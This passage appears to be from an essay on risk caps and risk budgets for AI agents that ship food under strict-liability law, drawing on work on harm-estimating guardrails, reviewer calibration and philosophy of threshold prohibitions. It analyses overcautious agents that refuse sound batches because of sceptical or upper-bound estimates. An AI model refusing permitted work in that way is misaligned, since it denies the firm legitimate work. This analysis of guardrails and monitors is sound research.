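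The game had 1,024 equally likely candidates for the hidden rule, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.005%. When α is close to zero, the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The experiment therefore gives little support for using the guaranteed bound as it stands. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution first among six open problems, which also include calculating the probabilities efficiently and correcting for a learned estimator's errors.

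Later work has developed the idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that could check another AI's actions and reject those whose probability of harm crosses a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) separates the system that makes predictions from the software that decides how to use them. Its guardrail withholds an output if the log-odds of harm would be too much higher than if the system abstained. This comparison would suit the bank, which can commit a breach by returning a payment as well as by passing it on. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), an agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes acting risky. The paper proves that the agent's own policy won't trigger any given simple event before a mentor does, but leaves versions that a computer could run to future work.

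### The cost of more cautious estimates

A separate system could estimate p, like the adviser in O'Keefe's 2022 sketch, so that the estimator has no orders to complete. Separation isn't enough by itself, because the overconfident reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study were already separate from the agents whose work they judged. Telling the reviewers to look for faults cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. But the GPT reviewer just lowered its estimated chances of success by about the same amount for good and bad fixes. Recalibration, which adjusts stated probabilities to fit past outcomes, worked better for that reviewer.

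In *NEXUS* (2026), a separate program scores the risk of an agent's plan. Recalibration also helped there, reducing the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5, though on a small set of synthetic cases. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) trains a separate calibrator on features of an agent's whole run, which may catch problems that a single late estimate misses.

A sceptical estimator also causes needless refusals. The fault-finding reviewers lowered their estimates for correct fixes by an average of 5 to 11 points. If a sceptical reviewer added 5 points to the estimated risk of every sound batch, each estimate would exceed a 2% cap, and an agent that couldn't test the batches would refuse to ship any of them.

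Upper bounds have the same drawback. Suppose 1,000 batches each have a 1% probability of being bad, but the figure is 6% under the most cautious plausible hypothesis. An agent that refuses any batch whose upper figure exceeds 2% will refuse them all, including about 990 sound ones. The firm avoids an expected loss of $200,000 but gives up $400,000 in profit. Testing the batches instead would cost $30,000, so an upper bound is more useful for deciding when to check than when to refuse. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the system goes ahead, abstains or defers depending on a range of probabilities for harm.

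A firm that trusts none of these estimates can test every batch. The firm then relies mainly on the laboratory's accuracy, which is easier to measure than the agent's because the firm can contaminate samples on purpose. If the laboratory catches all of 300 contaminated samples, the 95% upper bound on the share it misses is 1%. If it also clears 98% of good batches, a clear result lowers a 5% probability of adulteration to about 0.05%, even at that upper bound. The firm can thus support a 0.1% limit with 300 contaminated samples instead of 3,000 ordinary batches, provided that the starting probability is no higher than 5%. If the starting probability is 20%, a clear result leaves about 0.25%, which is above the limit. The firm will also refuse about 20 in every 1,000 good batches.

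The contaminated samples must also resemble real accidents, because cleaning fluid stirred evenly into a jar is easier to find than fluid at the bottom of a vat. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) similarly argues that checking an AI system's plans in a simulator guarantees nothing until someone has measured the simulator's errors against real outcomes.

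## Small risks repeated over many actions

Suppose the sauce maker solves the problem of estimation, and every batch its agent ships has exactly a 0.1% probability of being adulterated. The agent's cap is also 0.1%, so every shipment passes. If the firm ships 10,000 independent batches, it should expect

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

adulterated shipments. The probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

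The agent is almost certain to commit an offence, even though it never exceeds its limit. A clerk approving five shipments each working day would take about eight years to approve 10,000, whereas software could approve that many in days.

To keep the probability of any offence below 1%, the firm has to reduce the risk to about one in a million per shipment. If it uses the laboratory that catches 95% of bad batches, it needs three independent clear results for each batch. The tests would cost nearly $900,000 in all, to prevent ten offences that would cost the firm $200,000.

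### Two permitted acts and a forbidden pair

Philosophers have used the same arithmetic against absolute moral prohibitions. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) traces the general difficulty of applying such prohibitions to risky acts back to Robert Nozick in 1974. The version most relevant to a probability cap is in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006), which argues that a prohibition with a probability threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both.

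In their example, two skiers on different paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A man with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. He believes that he ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save the victims, but that he must never kill someone who endangers them by accident. He can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately. Suppose he must not shoot if the chance of killing an innocent person exceeds 10%, and each skier independently has a 9% chance of being innocent. Considered separately, he ought to shoot each skier. But if he shoots both, the chance that he kills at least one innocent person is about 17%, so he must not shoot both.

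Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, states the principle that this violates: if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" matters because one act can change the effect of another. If cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, cutting the red wire is right only if one leaves the blue wire alone. The skiers are different, because neither shot changes what the other does.

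Adjusting the threshold doesn't remove the conflict. Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that it affects any rule that permits some risks and forbids others by setting a fixed limit on each act's own risk. Such a rule can both permit and forbid the same conduct, depending on whether the conduct is described as one act or several.

### Three ways to keep the threshold

Patrick Hawley replied to Jackson and Smith in *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008). Huemer roughly describes Hawley's view as applying the threshold to sequences of acts as well as single acts. On that view, the man may shoot either skier, but once he has shot one he may not shoot the other.

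Huemer objects that this view has absurd results over long sequences of actions. Suppose courts convict only when the probability of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold. After millions of trials they will almost certainly have punished someone innocent, so the view would forbid nearly any criminal justice system in a large society. The view also leaves unclear whose acts belong to the sequence. If every jury's convictions count, each new jury needs stronger proof than the last. If only a jury's own convictions count, one jury might convict at 95% certainty while another needs 99%, because the second jury once convicted a defendant who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

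In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) instead base the prohibition on what each individual can object to. Each skier can object to his own 9% risk of being wrongly killed, but not to the other skier's. On Huemer's reading, an act or series of acts is permissible even if it has a high chance of wronging somebody, provided that no particular person's risk exceeds the threshold.

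Huemer objects that several small risks may fall on the same person, and that a threshold rule can permit a much worse act than one it forbids. With a 10% threshold, a soldier could not shoot one man who had a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, but he could bomb a building containing 500 people if there was a 10% chance that all of them were civilians.

Tarsney would apply the threshold to each choice separately, not to a series of choices as a whole. The man may then shoot both skiers, even with a single bullet, since he is still making two choices. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he faces one choice with a 17% risk, and he must let twenty people die. Tarsney admits this is very counterintuitive.

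### Counting offences

A strict-liability law forbids violations rather than risks. If the sauce maker ships two batches that each have a 1.5% chance of being adulterated, it may commit no offence, one offence or two, but shipping both is not a further offence. The conflict therefore comes from the agent's cap, not the law.

This makes Tarsney's solution more attractive for an agent than for a moral theory. Lee-Stronach warns that anyone who favours one way of dividing up conduct needs a reason for it that isn't ad hoc. A legal rule has such a reason, because courts have to count offences. On a natural reading of section 331(a), each shipment of adulterated food is an offence, so the cap should apply to each shipment.

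The developer still needs to choose carefully what counts as one shipment when setting a risk cap. Suppose a truck carries a hundred pallets from different batches, each with a 0.1% risk of being bad. The truckload has a 9.5% chance of including a bad pallet, so an agent with a 2% cap per shipment would refuse to send it, but it would send the same pallets in a hundred vans, one per van. The customers would be no safer, and the firm could commit several offences instead of one. To prevent this, the developer can have the agent add up the risks of everything it sends under one order.

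The reply from individual objections applies less well here. A person who buys one jar can hardly complain that the firm also sold jars to other people. But a customer who eats a jar every week for ten years, each from a different batch, has a 41% chance of eating at least one that is adulterated. Legal liability also depends on how many offences are committed, not on how many people have a complaint, and a strict-liability offence such as mislabelling a package may not harm anyone in particular.

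Hawley's approach would limit the total risk an agent could take over its whole career, and Huemer's objection then applies fully. If the limit were a 1% chance of ever committing an offence, an agent whose shipments each carried a risk of one in 100,000 would have to stop permanently after about 1,000 shipments.

A cap on the risk of each shipment is not enough either. Suppose a packaging supplier warns that ten of the 10,000 cases in the warehouse contain broken glass, but can't say which ten. Each case has a 0.1% chance of being bad, so an agent with a 0.1% cap ships them all, one by one, knowing that it will commit ten offences. Tarsney uses a similar comparison against absolute prohibitions. He starts with one person who takes a 1% risk of killing someone innocent to save ten others. He then has her take a thousand such risks, which makes at least one wrongful death 99.996% likely, and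 finally makes it certain that exactly ten innocent people will die. Each step is hard to reject, but the last permits killing that an absolutist must forbid. A sauce maker that would refuse to ship the 10,000 cases has the same reason to limit the total risk of its ordinary shipments.

### Expected sanctions add up

Huemer's own solution is to give a violation a large but finite weight W, so that a probability p of violation counts as p × W. The expected-sanction rule has this form, with the sanction as the weight. Expected losses add up, whether or not the risks are independent. If detection is certain, a 0.1% risk of losing $20,000 is an expected loss of $20 per shipment, compared with a profit of $400. For 10,000 shipments, the expected loss is $200,000 and the profit is $4 million. The agent therefore reaches the same decision whether it considers the shipments one at a time or together.

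It also treats ten expected crimes as reasonable if they come with $4 million in earnings. Adding up the risks consistently doesn't answer the objection that the law forbids an offence even when the gain from it exceeds the penalty.

The defence of absolute priorities by Lazar and Lee-Stronach also uses expected utility, but if benefits have an upper bound, the result can again depend on whether actions are assessed separately or together. In the earlier figures, benefits can't exceed 100 units and a violation counts as −5,000. If two shipments are worth 90 units each and each carries a 1.5% risk of a violation, either is worthwhile alone, since its expected loss is 75. But if the bound applies to their combined benefit, shipping both is worth at most 100 units and has an expected loss of 150. The developer would have to decide whether the bound applies to each shipment or to the total.

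Grouping also matters if penalties rise with repetition, as the maximum penalty does under section 333 after an earlier conviction. Suppose the firm loses a total of $20,000 from a first offence and $100,000 from each later one. Ten expected offences then cost about $920,000, not $200,000. If the profit were only $50 per shipment, an agent that treated every offence as the first would send all 10,000 batches and lose the firm about $420,000 on average. The agent should instead count the resulting increase in the cost of later offences as part of the cost of a first offence.

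### A shared risk budget

A firm can limit the total directly by giving its agent a risk budget for each week or month. Each shipment uses up its own factual probability, and the agent must keep the sum within the budget R:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ R.

If each bad shipment is one offence, the sum of the shipments' probabilities is the expected number of offences, so a budget that limits the sum also limits the probability of at least one offence. Dividing a budget of 1% equally among 10,000 shipments allows each a risk of one in a million.

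An unequal division is usually better, because some risks earn more than others. Suppose the budget is 1% for the week and four batches become ready in this order:

| Batch | Profit | p | Profit per 0.1 percentage points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | 0.8% | $50 |
| B | $300 | 0.3% | $100 |
| C | $240 | 0.3% | $80 |
| D | $220 | 0.4% | $55 |

An agent that accepts orders as they arrive ships A, has 0.2% of risk left and refuses the rest. An agent that can see all four orders ships B, C and D, which together use exactly 1% and earn $760. It would choose the same three under an expected-sanction rule with certain detection and any sanction between $50,000 and $55,000. Dividing the risk budget to maximise profit therefore amounts to putting a price on offences. But the firm fixes the total risk and that total determines the price, so a customer who offers $40,000 can only displace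 other orders, not increase the total.

The cap on single shipments has to stay alongside the budget, so that the agent can't use a large budget to ship a batch it knows is bad.

The agent also shouldn't get its budget back when a risky batch turns out to be sound. If it did, it could keep taking 1% risks until it committed an offence.

Once the budget runs out, an agent that refused every further risk would have to stop work, because almost every shipment carries some risk. The agent can make the budget last longer by testing shipments. In the example, a clear laboratory result cuts a small risk to about a twentieth, so the same budget covers about twenty times as many shipments. A test may therefore be worth buying to save budget, even when the expected fine alone would not justify it. The firm can also reserve part of the budget for emergencies, such as the relief kitchen, and require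 a manager's approval to use it.

Tarsney finds it implausible that one person may take a risk and another may not, merely because the second has used up more of her lifetime "moral risk budget". The objection also has some force against a firm's budget. A batch with a 0.05% risk is as safe on the last day of the month as on the first, and a customer who is refused it because the budget has run out did nothing to use that budget up. But a firm can defend a budget as a way of controlling its total offences without claiming that the last shipment is more wrongful than the first. A weekly or monthly budget also resets, whereas a lifetime limit would stop shipments permanently once reached.

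The firm must also decide which agents share a budget. If each agent has its own, the firm can increase the total by running more copies. Ten copies with 1% each have a combined budget of 10%. A budget shared by all copies of a model, at every firm that uses it, would prevent this, but Huemer's objection to counting every jury's convictions applies here too. The sauce maker's agent might have to refuse a sound order because a fish importer had used up the month's risk. Competing firms would also have to report their shipments to a common ledger.

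The deploying firm is the best choice to hold the risk budget, because it bears the criminal risk, it can see all its shipments, and its budget can cover human staff as well as software. A large firm would need a larger budget than a small one, or it would have to take far less risk per shipment. But if the budget grew in proportion to the number of shipments, it would limit only the average risk, and a firm that doubled its shipments could double its offences. A regulator that wanted to limit the national total would have to set the firms' budgets itself.

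### One wrong supplier record

A doubt about the facts can affect every shipment at once, as the doubt about the law did for the chocolate eggs. Suppose all 10,000 batches contain paprika from one supplier, and the firm's supplier record lists the paprika as free of a banned dye. There is a 0.1% chance that the record is wrong and every batch is adulterated; otherwise, none is. The usual $30 test detects cleaning fluid but not the dye. The firm can find out whether the paprika contains the dye by paying a laboratory $300 to analyse it.

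| | Independent faults | One shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per shipment | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected offences | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of at least one offence | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| Average number of offences if there are any | 10 | 10,000 |
| Cost of checking everything | $300,000 | $300 |
| Average loss avoided by checking | $196,000 | $196,000 |

The last row allows for the profit the firm gives up on bad batches and assumes the checks are never wrong. Testing every batch for independent faults costs $104,000 more than it saves. Checking the record costs $300 and saves $196,000 on average. Running the cleaning-fluid test on all 10,000 batches would not find the dye.

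In practice, somebody might discover the dye before the firm shipped all 10,000 batches. If a customer's laboratory found it after 500, the check would still save $9,800 on average.

An agent that considers one shipment at a time would never order the check, because for a single shipment it costs $300 and saves only $19.60. Here grouping matters even though the expected losses add up, because the firm pays for the check only once. If n shipments depend on a record, and C is the cost of checking it, the check is worthwhile when

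n × p × (L − b) > C.

With these figures, checking a record is worthwhile once sixteen shipments depend on it. An agent with a check-first rule therefore has to apply the rule to its records as well as to its shipments. It could first check the records that the largest number of planned shipments rely on, such as supplier approvals, recipes and label templates.

When the batches share a record, an agent with a 0.1% cap per shipment sends all 10,000, though it would refuse a single unrelated batch with a risk of 0.11%. This is the same fault as in Huemer's example of the soldier, who may risk killing 500 civilians but not one. As with the ten batches from one vat, a limit on the probability of any offence can let the agent ship them all, but a budget that adds up the risks stops it after ten shipments if R is 1%. Once the laboratory has cleared the paprika, the dye uses up none of the budget.

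The shared fault may also lie in the agent. If a model misreads a common date format and accepts expired safety certificates, it will probably make the same mistake at every firm that uses it. Separate budgets at a thousand firms would not reveal this, and each firm might see too few errors to notice a pattern. The developer could find the fault by testing the model once on certificates with known dates, and correcting it would protect all the firms.
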